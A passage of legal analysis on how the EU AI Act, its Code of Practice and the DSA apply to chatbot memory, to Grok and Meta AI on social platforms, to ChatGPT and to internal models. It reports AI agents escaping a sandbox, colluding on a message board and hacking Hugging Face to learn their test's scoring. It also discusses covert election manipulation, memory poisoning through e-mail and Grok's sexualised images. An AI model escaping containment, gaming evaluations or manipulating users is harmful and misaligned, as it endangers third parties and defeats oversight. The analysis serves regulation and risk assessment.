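A provider could test for sycophancy by giving a model the same false claims with memory off and on, and counting how often it agrees. If the model agreed with 10% of the claims without memory and 18% with it, memory would account for the extra eight percentage points. The provider should also test the model with an irrelevant history of the same length, in case long inputs alone make it more agreeable. If the provider plans to retrain the model while adding memory, it needs to test four versions (old and new parameters, each with and without memory)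 to separate the effects of retraining and memory.

Measuring persuasion and emotional reliance requires human participants. For persuasion, researchers would ask participants for their views before and after a conversation, and give the model information about only half of the participants. Reliance would take longer to measure, because one conversation isn't enough to tell whether someone has come to depend on a chatbot. Participants would have to use the chatbot for weeks, with memory turned on for some of them, chosen at random.

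Even a clear effect on users is not necessarily a systemic risk. Harmful manipulation, one of the risks the Code requires providers to assess, involves the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". A sycophantic chatbot with a good memory might confirm one user's belief in a conspiracy and another's faith in a bad business plan. Both users would be harmed, but the distortion might not count as strategic because nobody is steering them towards a chosen end.

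Suppose instead that someone inside our company secretly instructed the chatbot to favour one candidate in an election. Memory would let the model draw on earlier conversations to work out what each voter cares about, rather than guess from a single one. It could talk to one voter about hospital waiting times and another about rent, and neither would see what it told the other. This is very close to the "personalised targeting" that Samwald and colleagues describe, especially over many conversations. A much weaker model with the same personal information would probably be less persuasive, so the risk also depends on the model's capabilities.

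Outsiders could try something similar if memory draws on e-mail. An attacker might send the same misleading message to a million people, hoping to plant a false fact that the recipients' chatbots would later repeat as background knowledge. A provider could test whether its memory software accepts such messages, but the test would be meaningless without that software.

Emotional reliance is harder to classify because, as with a companion chatbot, an older model with the same memory might also cause much of the harm. It could still affect many people, since OpenAI describes memory as serving hundreds of millions of users. If memory seriously harmed one in 100,000 of 300 million users, that would be 3,000 people.

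Even harm to a single person can create a duty to report. If a signatory learns that its model's involvement led to serious harm to someone's mental health, it must normally report this to the AI Office within 15 days, or within 10 days if someone died. These reports can become evidence for a wider assessment.

### A chatbot's first six months

Suppose our company has signed the Code and launches its chatbot in the EU in March 2027, on a model that is among its most capable. It adds memory in June and, in August, a tool that sends e-mail from the user's account. It does not retrain the model. The three readings of Article 55(1)(b) lead to different assessments:

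| Step | Model-only reading | Model-in-context reading | Whole-product reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: launch | Assess the underlying model | Assess the model with its expected tools, filters and any memory already planned | Assess the finished chatbot |
| June: memory | No new assessment, because the parameters are the same | Check whether memory changes any risk scenario, and reassess those it materially affects | Reassess the chatbot, including how it stores and deletes memories |
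| August: e-mail tool | No new assessment | Reassess the scenarios that e-mail affects, with memory switched on | Reassess the chatbot, including the e-mail connection |

As a signatory, the company can't rely on the model-only column. If memory was on the product team's list in February, the first assessment should have covered it as part of the model's expected use. The June launch might then need only a light check that the finished feature works as the testers expected.

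If the company thought of memory later and the feature materially undermines its justification, the company needs a new assessment and an updated Model Report. If memory counts as a change to the model, the company should finish both before the June launch. If it doesn't, the company may finish somewhat later, but it has known about the feature since the spring and would struggle to justify a long delay.

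The August e-mail tool is an easier case, because the Code expressly mentions additional tools. If sending e-mail materially changes the risk, the company must finish its assessment before launch, so it must start the tests by early July. The testers should switch memory on for these tests. A model that can send e-mail might write a convincing fraudulent message, and it could write a considerably more convincing one if it also remembers the names of the user's colleagues and how they write to each other.

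If the company decides that neither feature is material, it can launch both without a new report. But the six-month update is due in September, and the company can't use the exception for unchanged affordances because it has added the e-mail tool. Unless one of the other two exceptions applies, it has to carry out a full assessment in September, when customers will have been using memory for three months. If it had updated the report in August instead, the next regular update would apparently not be due until February 2028.

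## Models built into the provider's own social platform: Grok and Meta AI

On a social network, a model's output can reach millions of people who never asked for it and harm people who appear in it without their consent. xAI, the developer of Grok, belongs to the same corporate group as the social network X, and Meta has put its assistant, Meta AI, into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Besides the AI Act, both companies have to follow the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest online platforms and search engines to carry out their own systemic-risk assessments.

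### What happened on X

X has used Grok since 2024 to generate text and images and to add context to posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). In late 2025 and early 2026, users found that a short instruction was enough to make Grok undress a real person in a photo. Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, as cited in The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of images of child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more.

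These are outside estimates, and an image can be sexualised without being illegal. The European Commission was more cautious when it opened a formal investigation into X on 26 January 2026. Its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) gives no figures and says some of the images "may amount to" child sexual abuse material, but it concludes that the risks "seem to have materialised, exposing citizens in the EU to serious harm".

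The Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform, including the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. It is also examining whether X broke a duty to send it a separate risk report before launching functions with a critical impact on the platform's risks. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) lists the DSA provisions at issue as Articles 34(1) and (2), 35(1) and 42(2).

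On the same day, the Commission extended an investigation it had opened in December 2023 to cover more of X's recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts people see. X had recently switched to one based on Grok. The 2023 investigation had already led to a €120 million fine in December 2025 for deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and restricting researchers' access to data, not for Grok's images.

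The Grok investigation still appears to be open. Vergnolle treated its outcome as undecided on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began.

She also found that none of X's three annual risk reports under the DSA had assessed Grok. One of the reports rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". After examining the legal and technical links between Grok and X, Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or one of the "related systems" that the DSA also covers. X could argue that Grok is a separate service from the social network the reports are about. Vergnolle's conclusion is hard to dispute when Grok replies in public under people's posts, but less obvious for Grok's own website and app.

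In January 2026 the Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. xAI has until August 2027 to bring any Grok model that was on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance.

### The model, the settings and the platform

Harm on this scale required a model that could make the images, a product that let people request them, and a platform that spread them.

Training enabled the image model to edit a photo realistically while keeping the face recognisable, but did not make it refuse these requests reliably. Vergnolle mentions accusations that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material. The images alone do not prove this, since an image model can combine things it learned separately.

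X's corrections suggest that much depended on the product's settings. On 14 January, X said it would stop users from depicting people in bikinis, underwear or other revealing clothing, but only where such images are illegal, according to Storyboard18's *EU opens probe into Elon Musk’s X over Grok sexual deepfake images*, which relays an Associated Press report. A limit that depends on the user's country is a rule in the product, because the model's parameters are the same everywhere. BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026), citing Politico, adds that the changes did not apply to people using Grok's built-in assistant. If so, a request that failed in one part of the product could still succeed in another.

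Through the platform, Grok could publish an altered photo of a woman as a public reply, where her followers might see it and other users could copy the request. A private app with the same model could have made the same picture, but the user would have had to publish it somewhere themselves.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each part contributed. A provider could separate the first two by sending the same 1,000 editing requests, using photos of consenting adults, to the unfiltered model, the built-in assistant and the version that replies in public. If the model carried out 900, the assistant 500 and the public version 50, the settings would account for the differences. Measuring the platform's contribution would require data on how many people saw each image and how often they shared it.

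Testing for sexual images of children is harder, because producing them can be a crime even for a tester. In recital 13 of the Omnibus, the European Union accepts such testing where national law provides a defence for it. A provider therefore has to check the law where its testers work before testing what an unfiltered model would produce.

### Does the image model pose systemic risk?

Grok may use separate language and image models. In products built that way, the language model reads the user's request and passes it to the image generator, much as an agent calls a search tool.

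An image model can be general-purpose under the Commission's rule of thumb while staying below 10^25 FLOP, the training compute above which the Act presumes systemic risk. xAI does not seem to have published a compute figure for its image model. If training took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, for example, xAI would have the documentation and copyright duties for that model but not the four duties in Article 55(1).

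The Commission could still designate the image model, and X's many users would be a reason to do so. But an image generator cannot write software or plan an attack on a network, so its capabilities are hard to equate with those of the most advanced models. xAI could also argue that the user numbers reflect X's popularity and are weak evidence about the model.

The answer changes if the same model reads the request and generates the image, because a leading language model was very likely trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. xAI evidently expects to have at least one model with systemic risk, since it signed the chapter of the Code that applies only to such models.

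Even if the two models are separate, xAI has to consider the image generator when it assesses the language model, because the Code lists access to other AI systems as a possible source of systemic risk. But the risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities, and the photos altered to undress people don't fit that condition well, because users could still have made them with a one-line request if Grok had used a much weaker language model. "Nudification" apps offer the same thing to people who look for them, while Grok made it available to everyone on a large social network and published the results.

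Appendix 1.1 of the Code includes non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material among the examples that signatories must draw on when they look for risks beyond the four compulsory ones. xAI therefore has to consider both but could conclude that they do not meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. That conclusion would be easier to defend for the images in this case than for, say, convincing fake videos of thousands of chosen people, made by a future model without human help.

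Grok's role in choosing posts may matter more for Article 55 than the images do. A recommender based on a language model can rank posts by what they argue as well as by who liked them. Whoever controls it could quietly promote one side of a political debate to millions of people, and harmful manipulation is one of the risks the Code requires providers to assess. A weaker model would probably do this more crudely, so this risk depends more clearly on the model's capabilities than the risk from the images does.

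### Recital 118

X already has to assess systemic risks under the DSA, so assessing Grok again under the AI Act could duplicate some of that work. Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, AI systems and models are subject to the DSA's risk-management framework "to the extent" that they are embedded in very large online platforms or search engines designated under the DSA. The corresponding AI Act obligations should therefore be "presumed to be fulfilled", unless significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover "emerge and are identified in such models".

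xAI could try to use this recital to avoid most of its Article 55 duties for Grok on X. However, the presumption reaches only as far as the model is embedded in the platform. xAI also offers Grok through its own website and app and sells API access, and a developer in Madrid who builds an agent with that API is not using X at all.

The presumption also covers only "corresponding" obligations. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks in Article 55(1)(b) has an obvious counterpart in the DSA, but the duties to prepare technical documentation for the model and protect it from theft do not. It is less clear whether adversarial testing under Article 55(1)(a) has one. A platform may well test its algorithms for a DSA assessment, but the DSA has no equivalent requirement to evaluate a model with state-of-the-art protocols.

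The exception makes the presumption hard to rely on in practice, because xAI can find out whether Grok poses serious risks outside the DSA only by testing for them. Waiting for signs of trouble makes little sense for a model that the Act already classes as posing systemic risk, even if the word "emerge" could be read to allow it. The provider should at least test for the dangers that a platform assessment would miss.

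It is less clear whether the platform must have assessed the model under the DSA. Read literally, Recital 118 requires only that the DSA's framework applies. X could then omit Grok from its risk reports and xAI would still benefit from the presumption, so possibly nobody would assess the model. A better reading is that the presumption can be rebutted and that a missing DSA assessment rebuts it. In any case, Recital 118 is not binding on its own, and Article 55 contains no exemption for platforms.

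Recital 32 of the later Omnibus calls the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation and audit duties "the first point of entry" for assessing AI systems embedded in large platforms, and it preserves the AI Office's power to enforce the AI Act afterwards. The word "first" implies that more may follow, which supports a narrow reading of the AI Act's recital 118. But recital 32 is about AI systems, so it does not settle which obligations a provider has for the model.

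### Two assessments of Grok

Both laws use the term "systemic risk", but they mean different things by it. For Grok on X, the two assessments compare as follows:

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act, with the Code for signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Who carries it out | X, as the platform's provider | xAI, as the model's provider |
| What it examines | The platform, its related systems and how people use them | The model, including its risks in the settings where people use it |
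| When | Every year, and before launching functions likely to have a critical impact | Throughout the model's lifecycle, with a full assessment before launch under the Code |
| Risks | Illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, public debate and public security; gender-based violence and harm to health, minors and well-being | Risks specific to high-impact capabilities. Under the Code, these always include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyber-attacks and harmful manipulation |
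| Outside scrutiny | A yearly independent audit, and data access for approved researchers | Independent external evaluators in most cases under the Code |

The overlap is largest for manipulation. If Grok's recommender favoured one party before an election, X would have to treat this as a risk to elections under the DSA, and xAI would have to consider it under the Code. Recital 118 is most persuasive here because one good investigation could serve both laws.

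For biological weapons, the overlap is mostly theoretical. Someone who asks Grok on X how to culture a dangerous virus is using the platform, and the result could threaten public security. But a platform's risk team mainly studies how content spreads and how moderators respond. It would have little reason to run a laboratory study of whether Grok helps novices, though an assessment of the model may need that kind of evidence.

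A model assessment can leave out just as much. For example, xAI could use one to show that Grok gives no useful help with weapons or hacking, without learning how many women had found altered photos of themselves under their posts.

### Meta AI

Meta, like xAI, trains its own models and belongs to a group that runs social networks. On the Commission's reading of recital 97, Meta places the underlying model on the market when it offers Meta AI to people in the EU. By Meta's figures, one of its earlier models, Llama 3.1 405B, took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, so Meta needs to consider whether Article 55 applies to its models.

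Unlike xAI, Meta has not signed the Code's safety chapter, so it has not agreed to consider intimate images when it looks for risks. It must show in some other way that it complies with Article 55, and it might be tempted to save work by relying on recital 118. Facebook and Instagram are designated platforms, so Meta could submit its DSA assessments of them and argue that these also cover Meta AI.

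The presumption does not cover private chats on WhatsApp. The DSA's rules for platforms concern services that spread information to the public, which can include WhatsApp's public channels but not a private conversation with Meta AI. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission drew a similar line when it designated Snapchat's social network but not its messaging service. Meta would therefore still have to assess the model for WhatsApp. If Instagram uses the same model, most of that assessment would serve for Instagram too, so the presumption would save Meta very little work.

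Where an assistant delivers its answers can change the risk considerably. If Meta AI shows an edited photo only to the person who asked for it, that person still has to decide whether to share it. Letting the assistant post edited photos under other people's pictures would remove that decision without changing the model. On the model-in-context reading, Meta would have to consider such a change when assessing any risk that depends on the model's capabilities. For other risks, the DSA would require Meta to assess the new function before launch if it was likely to have a critical impact.

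### ChatGPT as a search engine

Recital 118 became relevant to OpenAI on 31 August 2026, when the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot with this status. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the threshold as 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* says OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function over the six months to 31 March 2026, three and a half times the threshold. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties.

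The Commission regards ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" because it answers users' prompts "including by searching the web", according to a statement quoted in Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. People also use ChatGPT to draft letters, write code or talk about their problems, often without any search. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the 159.1 million search users are only part of ChatGPT's EU user base. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to cover in its DSA assessment, but they consider the question open.

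The answer also affects how the AI Act applies. If the DSA assessment covers only search, recital 118 can apply only to the model's use in search. If it also covers the chat function, OpenAI could argue that it is presumed to have met much of its systemic-risk duty for ChatGPT. That would be an odd result of a decision meant to increase scrutiny. The presumption would change little in practice, because OpenAI has signed the Code and sells the same models through its API.

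The DSA designation adds most for harms that Article 55 may not cover. OpenAI might be able to leave emotional reliance on ChatGPT out of its model assessment, because that harm may not depend on advanced capabilities. Under the DSA, OpenAI will have to assess its designated service's effects on minors and on users' mental well-being, however advanced the model is. Approved researchers will also be able to request data to study those risks. *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*, written by lawyers and published on Mondaq, predicts that the two sets of duties will run in parallel and warns that they "do not map neatly" onto each other.

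### The ban on systems that make intimate images

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned AI systems that generate or manipulate certain sexual content, regardless of which model they use or how few customers they have. The ban covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of that person in "sexually explicit activities", without that person's explicit consent (wording quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

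The law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a provider whose system can produce such images breaks the ban on supply only in two cases. The first is when the system is intended for this purpose, as a nudification app is. The second is when people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from the system without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

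Grok as it worked in early January 2026 would probably have fallen into the second case, at least where it produced nudity. Users needed only a photo and a one-sentence prompt, and they succeeded repeatedly. X's later limits might not have been enough if they applied only in some countries and left out the built-in assistant.

Many of the 1.8 million images would still have been outside the ban, because recital 12 of the Omnibus excludes realistic pictures of partly nude people if no intimate parts are visible. The ban therefore doesn't cover a picture of a colleague in an ordinary bikini, however humiliating, but it may cover one in a transparent bikini. For pictures of people in ordinary bikinis, the DSA's duties on well-being and gender-based violence are more useful.

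The same recital lists possible safeguards. Cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse requests both change the model, so a provider may have to retrain its model to comply with the ban, even though the ban applies to AI systems. Output filters and usage restrictions are part of the system around the model. Detecting abuse and acting on complaints require the provider to monitor how people use the system, which is much easier for a company that runs it on its own platform than for one that has released the model for anyone to download.

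This gives xAI and Meta a duty that does not depend on the 10^25 threshold, recital 118 or any argument about high-impact capabilities. It also covers products outside the DSA. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains that the DSA could deal with Grok because X had built it into a covered platform, but cannot regulate a separate nudification app in the same way. The DSA can at most help stop platforms from distributing one. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission asked Meta, Google Play, Google Search and Apple's App Store what they were doing about such apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The questions to Meta concerned its role as a distributor of other companies' products, not Meta AI.

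These rules leave less reason to stretch Article 55 to cover every serious harm a finished product can cause. Vergnolle doubts that the ban was needed and asks whether Europe should first enforce its existing laws. Her doubt is reasonable for Grok on X, because the DSA already required X to assess and reduce these risks. But a DSA assessment begins with the platform's own judgement, and X had judged the spread of child sexual abuse material to be a low risk. Under the ban, a product's legality does not depend on the provider's opinion of the risk. Victims can also complain to the authorities or go directly to court, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

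How strict the ban will be depends largely on what counts as an adequate safeguard. The Commission has published draft guidelines on this and other points and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

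## Models a provider uses inside its own company

Some models never reach a customer, because their developers use them only to write code, run experiments or answer questions from staff. Developers also often use a model internally before releasing it to the public. In his legal commentary *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025, updated May 2026), Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. He also cites METR's estimate that companies' internal models are on average about two months ahead of their public ones.

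A provider's staff may also get a riskier version of a model than the public does. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal agents that can change experimental code or start training runs.

A company that sells a model through an API has the full set of duties for that model. Its duties are much less clear for a model that it has not released and may never release.

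### Recital 97's exception

Under recital 97, the model duties "should in any case not apply" when a provider uses its own model only for internal work, as long as that work is not essential to a product or service it offers to others and does not affect people's rights. Without this exception, the recital's rule for providers' own systems would cover almost any in-house assistant, because a company can put a system into service for its own use.

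In paragraph 53 of the Guidelines, the European Commission considers a model to be on the market if the provider uses it for internal processes that either are essential for providing a product or service to third parties or affect the rights of people in the Union.

The Commission's conclusion depends on recital 97's main rule as well as the exception, because exempting some internal uses does not prove that every other internal use places a model on the market. The main rule requires that the provider has built the model into a system and put that system into service. In practice, providers will nearly always have done this, because staff cannot do much with a model until it has an interface, and usually tools and permissions.

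### Three internal uses

Suppose our company trains a new model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and gives it only to its own staff, some of whom work in Dublin.

A provider's engineers might use an internal model in a coding agent that writes most of the software for its public chatbot. The model stays inside the company, but the code it writes goes into a service for third parties. According to Kwon and Casper, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. At that level, the agent's work looks essential to the service. The provider could reply that its engineers can still write the code themselves, only more slowly. This is a good answer if the agent just suggests occasional corrections, but not if the provider no longer employs enough engineers to keep the chatbot running without the agent. In that case, on the Commission's reading,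 the provider has placed the model on the market even though it hasn't offered the model to anyone.

An agent that helps train the next model is harder to classify. Nobody outside the company benefits from the agent's work until that model launches, and the company might abandon the project, so it could argue that the work is not essential to any product it provides. But recital 97 does not require the product to exist already, and a company that sells models has to keep training new ones. The agent's work is more closely connected to a product if it involves evaluating the next model for systemic risk, because a signatory of the Code cannot launch a model without those evaluations.

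A single agent may do several kinds of work. Pistillo mentions AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent built on Gemini models. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve has made Google's data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the models it runs on. More efficient data centres help Google serve its customers, but that alone does not make AlphaEvolve essential to those services.

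The exception depends on whether the use affects customers or people's rights, not on how dangerous the use is. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and its definition of loss of control includes models that autonomously create or improve other models. Yet our company might more easily keep a research agent outside the duties than one that maintains its billing software.

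If an office assistant summarises meetings and drafts memos, the exception for internal use should apply. If managers also use it to rank job applicants or decide whom to dismiss, it affects people's rights, and on the Commission's reading the model then counts as placed on the market. Taken literally, the condition that people's rights are not affected could remove the exception almost entirely, because most office assistants handle personal data, and EU law protects such data as a fundamental right. It makes more sense to require a real effect on someone's rights, beyond the routine handling of staff e-mail, but neither recital 97 nor the Guidelines make this distinction.

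The company's Dublin staff also matter, because a provider puts a system into service for its own use only if that use is "in the Union", a phrase whose meaning Pistillo notes is unclear. If only staff in California could use the model, the company would have a fairly good argument that it had put nothing into service in the EU. Article 2(1)(c) also covers foreign AI systems whose output is used in the Union, and Pistillo thinks this could include research by an internal agent that European colleagues then use. But that provision concerns systems, and it does not treat supplying their output as placing a model on the market.

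### Models still in research

Article 3(63) excludes models still in research, development or prototyping from the Act's definition of a "general-purpose AI model". A model in training therefore does not yet meet the definition, so it cannot be a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk either. Article 2(8) goes further and excludes from the Act research, testing and development activity on models before they are placed on the market or put into service.

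The exclusion in Article 2(8) is hard to reconcile with paragraph 23 of the European Commission's Guidelines, under which a model's lifecycle and the duty to assess systemic risk both begin with the large pre-training run. If the exclusion covers all of a model's training, the Commission expects providers to assess systemic risk during a period that the Act leaves out. Pistillo considers it unclear whether the exclusion covers every stage of development or only some.

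The conflict is smaller if the duties begin at launch but also cover earlier development. A company that puts a model on the market in March would then have to show, among other things, how it dealt with risks during training the previous autumn. This reading fits Article 55(1)(b), which covers risks from a model's "development". But a company that abandoned a model before launch would have no duties for it, and the Commission could do little about a dangerous training run while it was happening.

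The exclusion for research models also appears to end once staff use the model for ordinary work. Recital 97 limits the exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. If staff also use a model to write code for the company's public chatbot, it no longer has that sole purpose, even if researchers are still improving it.

Article 2(6) separately exempts models and systems that a company has built specifically, and uses, for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The exemption can continue after researchers start using the model, but it is narrow. Recital 25 keeps other systems used for research within the Act and distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products.

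Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, to locate that boundary. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant. By analogy, training a model to behave deceptively in order to study deception would be scientific research, and so would training a simple model to find out how its internal computations work. Finding ways to get more training out of the same chips would be product research.

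Pistillo acknowledges the weaknesses of this comparison. The Large Hadron Collider is an enormous scientific project, and EU data protection law counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. A method from pure research may also end up in the company's next product. Even so, a company that sells models will find it hard to show that its most capable internal model has only a scientific purpose.

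### Does the Act cover internal models at all?

Pistillo concludes that the Act arguably covers most internal deployment, but he considers the question open. His preferred argument, which uses recital 97, is that a company that gives its staff an AI system puts that system into service, so the general-purpose model inside it counts as placed on the market.

Pistillo also considers the broader argument that "placing on the market" itself includes supply within a company. Article 3(10) requires supply for use "in the course of a commercial activity", and the EU's regulation on deforestation counts use in a trader's own business as commercial. He admits that this reading would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service. It would also make recital 97's rule for providers' own systems largely unnecessary.

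The Guidelines support his argument less than they appear to. He quotes the Commission's example as a model "used for internal processes", but the full example covers only processes that are essential to what the company offers third parties, or that affect people's rights. He also omits these conditions from his summary of when the model duties begin. The recital 97 argument is sound for a coding agent that keeps a public service running, but not for every internal tool.

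Pistillo's argument from consistency is better. If internal general-purpose models were outside the Act, its rules could apply to a narrow tool that a company uses to sort CVs but not to a far more capable model used in the same company. An opponent could answer that the Act often imposes heavier duties on systems than on models, and that regulators have little reason to intervene when a model affects nobody outside the company. That answer is reasonable for an office assistant but less so for an agent with access to the company's training runs.

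The legal basis for applying the obligations to an unreleased model is weaker than for a public chatbot, where the articles themselves offer some support. It rests mostly on recital 97, and a recital cannot override an article, as Pistillo himself argues about another recital. But a company that dismisses recital 97 as non-binding also loses the recital's exception for internal processes and has to argue from the articles alone.

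Kwon and Casper see further problems even where the Act applies. Companies can change internal systems continuously, without the release dates on which much regulation depends, and providers decide for themselves whether a change is "material". Regulators also don't get the signals that follow a public launch, such as user complaints and tests by outside researchers. California's frontier-model law, SB 53, avoids part of the uncertainty by expressly requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use. Kwon and Casper note that it also requires quarterly summaries but leaves some key terms undefined.

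These problems may matter more as models improve. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced future systems to be deployed first inside the companies that build them. One danger they describe is a system that secretly pursues its own goals, which could do more damage if it had access to the company's research.

### What the Code asks about internal use

Signatories accept some duties for internal use regardless of how a court reads recital 97. In the Code's glossary, Samwald and colleagues define the use of a model as use "by the Signatory or other actors". Under Measure 1.1, each signatory writes a framework for managing systemic risk that takes into account the models it is developing, selling or using. The signatory must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the compute threshold, and at least two weeks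 before launch.

Measure 4.2 has the greatest practical effect. A signatory may proceed with a model's development, supply or use only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Suppose a signatory finds that its new model poses an unacceptable risk because it is so good at breaking into networks. Even if the company cancels the launch, it must reduce the risk and assess it again before letting its 2,000 engineers carry on using the model. It might, for example, cut the model's internet access and limit it to a small team.

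Once the company launches a model, Measure 7.1 requires its Model Report to describe how the company has used the model, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". The report must also cover versions that only staff use. Under Measure 7.3, it must describe how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including any plans to use other AI in that work. The AI Office can therefore learn from the report on a public model that the company is using a second, unreleased model to help build the public model's successor.

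The Code is weaker for a model that stays in-house, because the full assessment, the Model Report and the monitoring all depend on the model being placed on the market. The lighter tests apply earlier, and the company could make internal release one of their trigger points, but the Code does not require it to. If a company uses a model internally for a year and never launches it, the AI Office may receive only the general framework.

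One security rule does apply before launch. Signatories must protect a model throughout its lifecycle against several kinds of attacker, including insiders, and the Code defines insider threats to include AI models as well as people. A company that gives agents access to its own network should therefore plan for an agent that tries to get out of that network.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also reached other outside systems, including those of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

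*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the attack on Hugging Face involved GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one model that OpenAI had not released. OpenAI said in *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026) that no model planned for upcoming release was involved. It has since retired the unreleased model, which it says "was never intended for public release", according to The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies*.

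OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems based on real software flaws. In each problem, an agent is told about a flaw and has to write code that exploits it. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work. The agents ran in sandboxes, which OpenAI describes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. The agents had no general internet access but could obtain software packages through another program on OpenAI's network. They found a previously unknown flaw in that program and used it to reach the internet.

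The research organisations METR and Redwood Research analysed the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. METR reported that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages on an improvised board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their apparent aim was to learn how the test was scored. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the 91-page analysis covers only 7 to 13 July. It therefore does not independently examine what OpenAI's staff knew in June.

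The research exclusions do not cover OpenAI's internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, because they apply only to work done before a model reaches the market. Under the Code, a variant of Sol that refuses fewer requests is a version of the same model. OpenAI might argue that recital 97 exempts any purely internal use, even of a model it sells. A better reading is that the recital's exception concerns only whether internal use counts as placing a model on the market. Once a model is on the market, Article 55(1)(b) applies to risks from its use, whether by the provider or anyone else.

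The retired model, by contrast, may never have become a general-purpose model under Article 3(63) if OpenAI used it only for research. If that exclusion does not apply, recital 97's condition about people's rights gives an odd result. A sealed test affects nobody's rights, so the model would be exempt when the test began. If the agents then broke into a system and took people's personal data, the exemption would end, but too late to assess the risk beforehand. It would be more sensible to ask at the start whether the planned use could foreseeably affect people's rights.

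The intrusion did not involve a customer product. Assessing ChatGPT as a whole product would probably have missed the danger, and so would testing the underlying model alone, because the agents needed many parallel runs and a route out of the sandbox. On the model-in-context reading, the provider's own laboratory is one of the settings in which it uses the model. The Code calls for tests with strong elicitation and few safeguards, which can make a test more dangerous than ordinary use, so a provider should assess the sandbox, its connections and its monitoring before starting such a test.

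### Was it a reportable serious incident?

Under Article 55(1)(c), providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay". Commitment 9 of the Code gives signatories specific deadlines for their first report to the AI Office, depending on the harm. They have two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyber-attack. An intrusion into another company's systems by hundreds of agents fits the five-day category well.

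OpenAI could object that the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches. Article 3(49) covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Since the Act's definitions prevail over the Code's, whether an incident counts as serious would depend on what the agents did. Taking personal data could breach EU data protection law, and destroying valuable files could seriously harm property, but merely getting into a system might do neither.

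The objection is arguable, but accepting it would leave the five-day category with little purpose, because breaches that caused one of the Act's listed harms would already be reportable under the other categories. Samwald and colleagues evidently expected signatories to report serious breaches in their own right. On balance, OpenAI had a duty under the Code to report this breach, but its duty under the Act alone is less certain.

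The five days start when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonably likely link is enough. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it found on 20 July that its agents had likely carried out the attack, which would make the first report due by 25 July. If OpenAI had good reason to suspect its agents on 16 July, the report would have been due by 21 July, the day Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) covered OpenAI's public admission.

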